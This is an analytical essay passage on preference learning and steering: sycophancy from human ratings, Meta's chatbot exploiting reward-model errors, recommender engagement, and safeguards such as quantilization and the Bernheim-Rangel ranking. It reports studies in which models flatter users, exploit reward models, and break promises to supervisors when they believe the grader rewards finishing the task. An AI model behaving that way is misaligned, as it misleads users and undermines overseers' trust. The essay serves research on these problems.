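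Nie and colleagues found a more mundane reason why a thumbs-up might reward flattery. Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, when chatbots often say things like "thank you" or "have a good night". A model that predicts thumbs-up reactions can therefore learn to favour pleasantries, even if users were approving of something said earlier. Users also seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but often give one to the final answer it made possible. Meta decided to use these predictions only to help select training examples, and not to train its chatbots on them directly.

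Optimizing for raters' preferences caused a different problem in the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7 percent of the time. Yet in a week-long trial, the new version hardly changed how often people used the chatbot, and active users used it 2.9 percent less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model's predictions of what people like.

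Most other versions increased use, by up to 19.4 percent among active users. These trials measured engagement, not whether people were glad of the extra time. The increase could have come from better conversations or from a chatbot that was harder to resist.

Human ratings may also be a weaker source of flattery than the GPT-4o case suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how strongly chatbot replies in three human preference datasets endorsed users' claims. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply, and by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects diverse values from people in five countries.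 In many cases, the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whoever selects the raters and writes their instructions may therefore influence whether a chatbot learns to flatter. But the two datasets contain different people and conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the question was asked.

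Bhattacharjee and colleagues also produced flattery without new human ratings. Across 14 models, placing a matching description of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model against an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. Flattery in a product is therefore weak evidence that training has exploited contradictions in people's preferences.

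### Pleasing an automated grader

A system might also pursue the approval of whatever grades it, whether a person or a program. This is hard to detect because a system pursuing approval behaves the same as one pursuing its developer's wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two aims by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though completing the task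 meant breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A test involving falsified reports gave a similar result. The researchers also planted beliefs about trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, and measured the models' choices on 14 kinds of coding task. When the grader's supposed preference conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law, later versions sided with the grader more often on average. Their choices changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

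Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short coding tasks, so the trend may not hold for every model. The experiment provides evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model favour its grader's preferences over people's. Because the grader was an automated program, the experiment doesn't provide evidence that the model exploits human inconsistency.

### What people click and what they say they want

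Recommender systems more closely match the inconsistency found in the laboratory, because people can click on one thing and say they want another. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Their user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, much like the music listener in Shirali's model. The platform tries to benefit the user but sees only her engagement. More engagement can be good or bad for her, depending on how the platform changes its content to produce it.

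A small example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose the first video a woman watches in the evening is worth 5 points to her, and each further video costs her 1 point in lost sleep. After every video, impulse leads her to watch another with probability $p$. On average, she watches $1/(1-p)$ videos and gains

$$5-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points. If $p$ is 0.5, she watches two videos and gains 4 points. If the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching and $p$ rises to 0.9, she watches ten and loses 4 points. A platform that judged its success by viewing time would see a fivefold improvement. If it instead got her to watch more by finding more videos that were worth her time, both she and the platform would benefit. Viewing time alone doesn't distinguish these two changes.

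Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for such a conflict on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with those the same users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political posts.

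Of all this evidence, the audit comes closest to showing a system in use that benefits from inconsistent preferences, since engagement and users' own ratings favoured different political posts. As in the preference reversals, the ranking depended on the method of measurement. But some of the difference has a simpler explanation. Someone can reply angrily to a hostile post without wanting more posts like it. An algorithm that treats the reply as a sign of interest misinterprets consistent preferences, just as a value learner does when it has the wrong model of someone's behaviour. Some users may also enjoy hostile posts but not want to admit it to a researcher.

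To tell these explanations apart, researchers could record what each person clicks on, how long she reads and whether she replies in anger, then ask her about the same posts that evening and again a week later. If the algorithm's gains came mainly from posts that she repeatedly chose to read but consistently said she did not want, it would be more likely that the algorithm was exploiting her inconsistent preferences. If the gains came from angry replies, the algorithm would be making an ordinary error about what she likes.

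## Safeguards and what each one costs

If users click on hostile posts but say they don't want them, a platform could act only where clicks and stated wishes agree. This would stop it from profiting from the disagreement but leave it with no guidance about hostile posts. Other safeguards against steering have similar trade-offs, and several pass the influence to someone else.

### Judgements that survive every frame

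*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) develops a general rule of this kind for economists. It describes a choice situation by its options and its "ancillary conditions", which are features such as timing, wording or a default that can affect what someone chooses but shouldn't count when judging how good the options are for her. Option x ranks above option y if she never chooses y when x is available in the situations that count. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the rule leaves the pair unranked.

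This ranking cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it put x above y, y above z, and z above x, and someone offered her all three. She could not choose y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument rules out longer cycles, but it relies on knowing what she would choose from all the options at once. If only choices between pairs count, the ranking can still contain a cycle, as it would for the woman who compared four flats.

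She preferred flat x to y, y to z, z to w and w to x, and also x to z and w to y. Suppose that when she sees three or four flats together, she adds up each flat's ranks for rent, commute and daylight and picks the one with the lowest total. That puts x first, followed by w, z and y. How much the rule can then determine depends on whether the letting agent's agendas also count.

| Choices that count | Rankings that survive | Flats with nothing ranked above them |
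|---|---|---|
| Pairs, and three or four flats shown together | x above y and z, w above y, y above z | x and w |
| The same, plus the agenda that ends at y | x above z, y above z | x, y and w |
| The same, plus an agenda ending at each of the others | None | All four |

The agent's agenda led her to choose y from a list that included x, so the rule no longer ranks x above y, although x is better in every way. To restore that ranking, someone has to decide that the agenda doesn't count.

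Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations in which a person is wrong about what her options are. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before crossing, but their decision to cross isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. The same test might exclude the agenda if the woman thought each question was the last. But the renter who looked ahead in Ali and colleagues' model foresaw every offer and still ended up in y, so the test would not exclude her agenda. When people disagree about whether to exclude a situation, Bernheim and Rangel suggest working out the ranking both with and without it.

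Bernheim and Rangel object to letting the woman herself decide which agendas count, because her decision would be one more choice, made in a situation of its own. Giving it priority over her other choices would need a justification, and asking her to choose again would raise the same question about that choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* concludes more broadly that any attempt to clean up preferences requires outside judgements about what is good for people to decide which conditions are ancillary.

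The rule stops an optimizer from creating a ranking by finding one favourable frame, because all the frames have to agree. A single unfavourable frame can still remove a ranking, so the optimizer's influence is mostly the power to block, as it is when an AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Whoever decides which situations count has more power, because excluding situations can add rankings but never remove them. Leaving out inconsistent raters is a decision of this type, and it changed some of the majority labels in Ghafouri and colleagues' simulations.

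Bernheim and Rangel's rule often leaves the system without an answer. Suppose a student would pay at most \$16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and at most \$56 after seeing a high one. The rule ranks the keyboard above \$10 and below \$60, but it cannot compare the keyboard with \$30. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as such inconsistencies shrink, their rule approaches the ordinary one. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a person's choice.

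Random slips make the problem worse. If she slips in 5 percent of her choices and a learner tests the same pair in 20 frames, the chance that at least one slip removes a ranking she really holds is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

A designer could relax the rule and rank x above y if she chooses y less than 10 percent of the time when x is available. Cycles of ten or fewer options would still be impossible, because she would have to choose each option less than 10 percent of the time when offered all of them, and those percentages couldn't add up to 100. But the system would then overrule some of her choices on the designer's guess that they were mistakes.

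Agreement between frames also doesn't protect someone whose values have changed. Bob the believer wants conspiracy theories however anyone asks him. The rule would leave the matter unranked only if it still counted the choices he made before his conversion.

### A true preference beneath the errors

A system that has to act needs some way to handle unranked pairs. Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without her errors, a method called preference purification. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes it as the dominant approach to measuring the welfare of inconsistent people. Its defenders see it as helping people pursue their own goals. A visitor who looks the wrong way before crossing a road wants to cross safely, so warning him doesn't impose anyone else's values on him. If all inconsistencies were mistakes of this sort, purification would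 recover one true ranking for each person. This would remove the underdetermination, so an optimizer could gain nothing by choosing between frames.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the method treats people as if a rational agent were trapped inside each of them, behind a layer of psychology that distorts its choices. Thoma illustrates how implausible this is with another choice between flats. Someone might take the small flat near work after an annoying commute, but the large one near open country if the estate agent's office has beautiful pictures of nature. If she had an inner self with a settled preference, at least one of these choices would probably show weakness of will. More likely, she has never settled how much space and nature matter to her.

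Purifying preferences may not require an inner self that already holds the purified ones. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together properly. The purified preferences are then the ones she ought to have. Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but she denies that this makes their welfare precisely measurable. She calls this inference the precision fallacy. A requirement to have some consistent ranking doesn't determine which one, and the person's existing attitudes may not either.

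In the example of the four flats, one economist might change as few of the woman's answers as possible. Reversing one, so that she prefers w to z, gives the consistent order w, x, y, z. Another economist might add up each flat's ranks on rent, commute and daylight, which gives x, w, z, y and reverses three of her answers. Both methods are reasonable and give transitive orders, but they put different flats first. Thoma makes the same point about Allais's gambles. Someone who takes the certain prize in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second can become consistent by taking more risk in the first or less in the second. Thoma suspects there is often no psychological fact about which change is truer to the person.

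Economists who repair a person's inconsistent preferences may bring in their own values. Thoma points out that the classic discussions of nudging tend to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier option, and that one method for removing bias from risky choices imposes risk neutrality. Either standard might be a good one, but it no longer comes only from the person. Thoma also warns that economists may intervene needlessly. If someone switches between two flats at no cost, and nothing settles which they should prefer, they are not acting against their interests, yet an economist trying to make their preferences consistent may try to make them stick with one.

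For a value learner, purification moves influence over the result from whoever asks the questions to whoever writes the model of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone places no limit on the preferences that could be inferred using such a model, though public scrutiny would rule out most of the stranger models. Users would also find the result hard to challenge, because the system would present it as what they really want. Thoma's argument applies only where a person's attitudes are vague or unsettled, so it gives no reason to stop correcting clear mistakes such as the pedestrian's. She recommends either accepting that some of a person's interests are indeterminate, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does, or using an openly chosen outside standard under democratic control.

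A third approach, from Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, is to construct a single utility function without assuming that the person already has one. It starts from what he calls partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make in their heads, such as imagining an evening with a cigarette and the same evening without one. The procedure would weight these comparisons and combine them. It would also use the person's preferences about their own preferences, so a smoker's wish to be rid of a craving could reduce the weight of that craving. Armstrong aims for a result good enough to avoid disaster, since he does not think there is one correct synthesis.

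This avoids the precision fallacy, but the designer has to choose the starting weights and decide what happens when the smoker's preferences about his preferences also conflict. A system that cannot change these rules has less control over the result than one that can, but it could still try to influence which comparisons the person makes. The agenda also depends on identifying the comparisons people make in their heads, and if the system has to infer them from behaviour, it faces the same ambiguity as before.

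### Limiting the search

Both approaches try to improve the answers a system acts on. Another approach is to make the system worse at finding answers that suit it. Only one of the twelve orders of the four flats leads to y, so a system that picks an order at random will rarely reach y, but one that searches every order always will.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise between these two extremes called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the ones a person would ordinarily take. The system ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps a fixed share from the top, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how common each was to begin with. A system that keeps the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as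 likely as it was. In general, if $D(a)$ is the ordinary probability of action $a$ and $q$ is the share that the system keeps, the new probability satisfies

$$Q(a)\leq \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary question orders would end with a value learner reaching a disastrous conclusion. In the worst case, every one of those orders also scores well on the system's goal and falls in the top tenth. Even then, they make up at most

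$$\frac{0.001}{0.1}=1\%$$

of what the system picks from. A full search chooses a disastrous order every time if one of them has the highest score. Quantilization therefore limits reach by making rare results unlikely, whatever the reason they are bad, and the designer doesn't have to recognise them in advance.

Quantilization gives much weaker protection against a system steering toward results that ordinary questioning often produces. If the letting agent keeps all twelve orders, the woman ends up in flat y about 8 percent of the time. This rises to 17 percent if he keeps the half he likes best, and 33 percent if he keeps the best quarter. Flat w wins in five of the twelve orders, so an agent who wanted her to take w could guarantee it while keeping as many as five orders.

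The limit must also apply to the interview as a whole. If a system quantilizes each question separately, keeping the top tenth each time, three questions can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as likely, which could turn a 1-in-1,000 disaster into a certainty. Risk also accumulates across interviews, even when the system applies the limit to each whole interview. At a 1 percent risk per interview, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent interviews is about 63 percent. MIRI notes that Taylor found that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and that their safety depends heavily on how the designer specifies the base distribution.

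Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, set out more exactly what the guarantee assumes. Let $U$ be the score the system can see and $I$ everything else that matters, so that the true value of an action is $U+I$. If $I$ is never positive and ordinary behaviour loses at most $k$ through it on average, the expected true value of a quantilizer's choice is at least

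$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

So the guarantee holds even if the designer forgets to mention some harms, provided that ordinary behaviour rarely causes them. It disappears if the effects hidden from the system can also be good without limit. Suppose 999 ordinary actions each do 1 unit of hidden harm and one does 999 units of hidden good. The average is zero, but a system that drops the one good action does only harm. Multiplying all the numbers by a million would keep the average at zero but make the loss a million times larger. In such cases, only plain imitation of ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

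Carey explains that letting the system search freely and subtracting points for unusual actions is less safe, because a system that maximises such a mixed score usually settles on one action. If that action was rare in the base distribution, its hidden harm could be enormous while barely affecting the average harm.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks with flawed scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, and on all three tasks they did better by the designer's standard than systems that maximised the flawed score. But a quantilizer clearly beat a system that just imitated people on only one task, which involved making a simulated figure hop. On the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The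 main practical drawback is therefore that a system kept close to ordinary behaviour may hardly improve on it.

Carey's post *When to use quantilization* lists several conditions a task must meet for the method to work well, and leaves open whether realistic tasks meet them. One is that doing slightly better than a person is enough. Interviewing someone about her values may meet this condition, because the questions don't need to come in a brilliantly unusual order. It is less clear whether anyone could build a large model that quantilizes. In a discussion hosted by the research organisation Forethought, a researcher behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train quantilizers is an open problem.

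A simpler way to limit a search is to generate a few candidates and keep the best. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this method, known as best-of-N, and proves that if the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve, even a perfect judge choosing among $N$ candidates gains at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations over the average. The best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Going from ten candidates to a thousand therefore roughly doubles the possible gain, but it also raises the chance that the candidates include a 1-in-1,000 disaster from 1 percent to 63 percent, and the system will pick that disaster if its score favours it.

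These safeguards restrain only systems whose designers want to restrain them. A company or lobby that supplies arguments from outside the system can search without limit for persuasive ones. If those arguments become part of what people ordinarily say and read, they also change the base distribution.

### Who asks, in what order, and who can refuse

A designer could also remove the system's incentive to search. The letting agent steers the woman to y because he gains if she takes it. An adviser on a flat fee would have no such incentive, and neither would an AI interviewer whose reward didn't depend on which values it recorded. A second system could then act on those values without choosing the questions. Counterfactual learning, which Armstrong and colleagues proposed as a fix for riggable processes, has a similar purpose within a single system.

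Separating the system that asks about a person's preferences from the system that acts on them removes a motive for steering her answers, but the interviewer can still influence them unintentionally. Thoma's economists did not profit from healthy food and still leaned towards it, and Dai's honest adviser had no hidden aim. The separation may also be incomplete. Two systems built from the same model may share goals or biases, and the system that acts may deal with the person every day and could change her views before the interviewer meets her. An interviewer that doesn't know which decisions are coming will also spend time on questions that turn out not to matter.

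Randomising the order of the four flats protects against a questioner who is biased or has a stake in the result, as long as the questioner doesn't control the random draw. The agent can no longer choose the result, but the woman's preferences still don't fully determine it, and she may end up in the worst flat by bad luck. Trying many orders is more informative because it shows that her answers depend on the order. She can't easily go through them all, though, because she will remember her earlier answers and may repeat them to appear consistent. Researchers can give different orders to different people, but this measures the effect on a group rather than on her.

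Random order also doesn't protect against someone who controls the list. In the second town, no order led to flat s until the agent added t, which beats p, q and r but loses to s. If the five flats are shown in random order, the woman ends up in s whenever it comes last, because t has already beaten the other three. Adding t therefore raises the chance of s from zero to one in five, without the agent interfering with the order. Randomising the wording of questions has the same weakness, because someone has to write the versions the system draws from.

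Giving the starting self a veto would directly limit where the process can end up. The designer records what the person thinks before any interviews or arguments begin, and later rejects any result the person would have refused at that point. The starting Armstrong could then stop the sequence that ends with the destruction of all life, even though each of his later selves approved of the next step. But a starting self could also block changes for the better, as the eighteenth-century opponent of equal rights would have done.

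Bernheim and Rangel's argument about choices between choices also applies here. The starting self's refusal is a judgement made at one moment, in one frame, and nothing in the person's choices gives that moment priority. A designer who treats the refusal as final is assuming that it has priority. That assumption is defensible if the main danger is an optimizer that hasn't yet had the chance to influence the person, but not if the influence began earlier. For example, a recommender system that has shaped someone's views for years will also have shaped the self that holds the veto.

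The veto also does little where the person had no opinion at the start. The billionaire who wanted help finding a good charity would have accepted any of several, so his starting self would not have vetoed whichever one the valet favoured. Even where the person did have an opinion, someone has to keep an accurate record of it. Most people in the choice-blindness experiments missed at least one reversed answer in their own handwritten survey, so they could not be relied on to notice if the record had been changed. It would have to be kept where the optimizer cannot edit it.

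### Targets other than preferences

These safeguards all keep a person's preferences as the target and try to protect them from interference, but some researchers think preferences are the wrong target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. It also summarises a 2024 criticism by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues of what they call the preferentist approach. That approach assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that an AI system trained on preference data will be safe.

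Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people affected. An AI assistant would then behave as a good assistant should, much as people expect a doctor to explain a drug's side effects even to a patient who would rather not hear about them. The letting agent's role might include a duty to show all the flats together and to mention that x is still available. He would have to give up his favourite agenda, and people could tell if he broke the rule without knowing the woman's true preferences.

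Such standards make it harder to steer people individually, because an optimizer cannot change a professional duty by influencing one patient in a weak moment. The agent can still choose which true facts to emphasise. The standards also don't determine which flat the woman should take, so an AI system that has to choose for her will need some account of what she wants. And a general standard can fit an unusual person badly, even one who knows exactly what she wants and has good reasons for it.

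*Full-Stack Alignment* argues for richer descriptions of values, called thick models. A ranking records that someone puts honesty above tact, but not that she does so because honesty makes trust possible. Without the reason, a system can't tell a lasting value from a habit or the effect of social pressure. One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who answers with a slogan such as "pro-life" is asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, which might be whether the words are kind or supportive. The method records these criteria as their values, and people who disagree about abortion may share them.

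Interviewing people about the reasons behind their values would probably reduce the effect of the simplest frames. Seeing an unrelated number can raise the price someone offers for a keyboard, but it is unlikely to change her reasons for valuing honesty. A lobby that fills a consultation with slogans would also achieve less if the interviewer asked everyone to explain them. However, designers would have to decide what qualifies as a value, and an interview takes far longer than a click. *Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

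Steering could still move to the new target. Its supporters warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, a person's own preferences become hard to tell apart from suggestions she merely accepted. They make this point about values recorded as plain text, but it seems to apply equally to an AI interviewer that helps her put her criteria into words. Asking for reasons may even strengthen a suggestion instead of exposing it, as it did in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments. The order in which philosophers saw cases also affected which moral principles they accepted, and principles are much closer to thick values than prices are.

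One test in *Full-Stack Alignment* accepts a new value only if it improves on the old one, for example by correcting an error or omission. This would exclude a change that came from exhaustion or advertising, but it might not exclude Armstrong's seven steps. His second self could say that caring only about humans had left out animals, and his fourth could say that caring only about sentient creatures had left out the rest of life. Whether each step really corrects an omission is a question about values, and an optimizer could try to influence the answer.

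If every assistant follows the same negotiated standard, an optimizer that influences the negotiation affects all their users at once. To steer systems that learn from individuals, it has to influence people one by one, and what works on one person may fail on the next. A company with a large legal department may find it easier to influence a negotiation than to persuade millions of people separately. But negotiations can take place in public, in front of opponents with their own reasons to object, whereas a private conversation with a chatbot usually has no witness.
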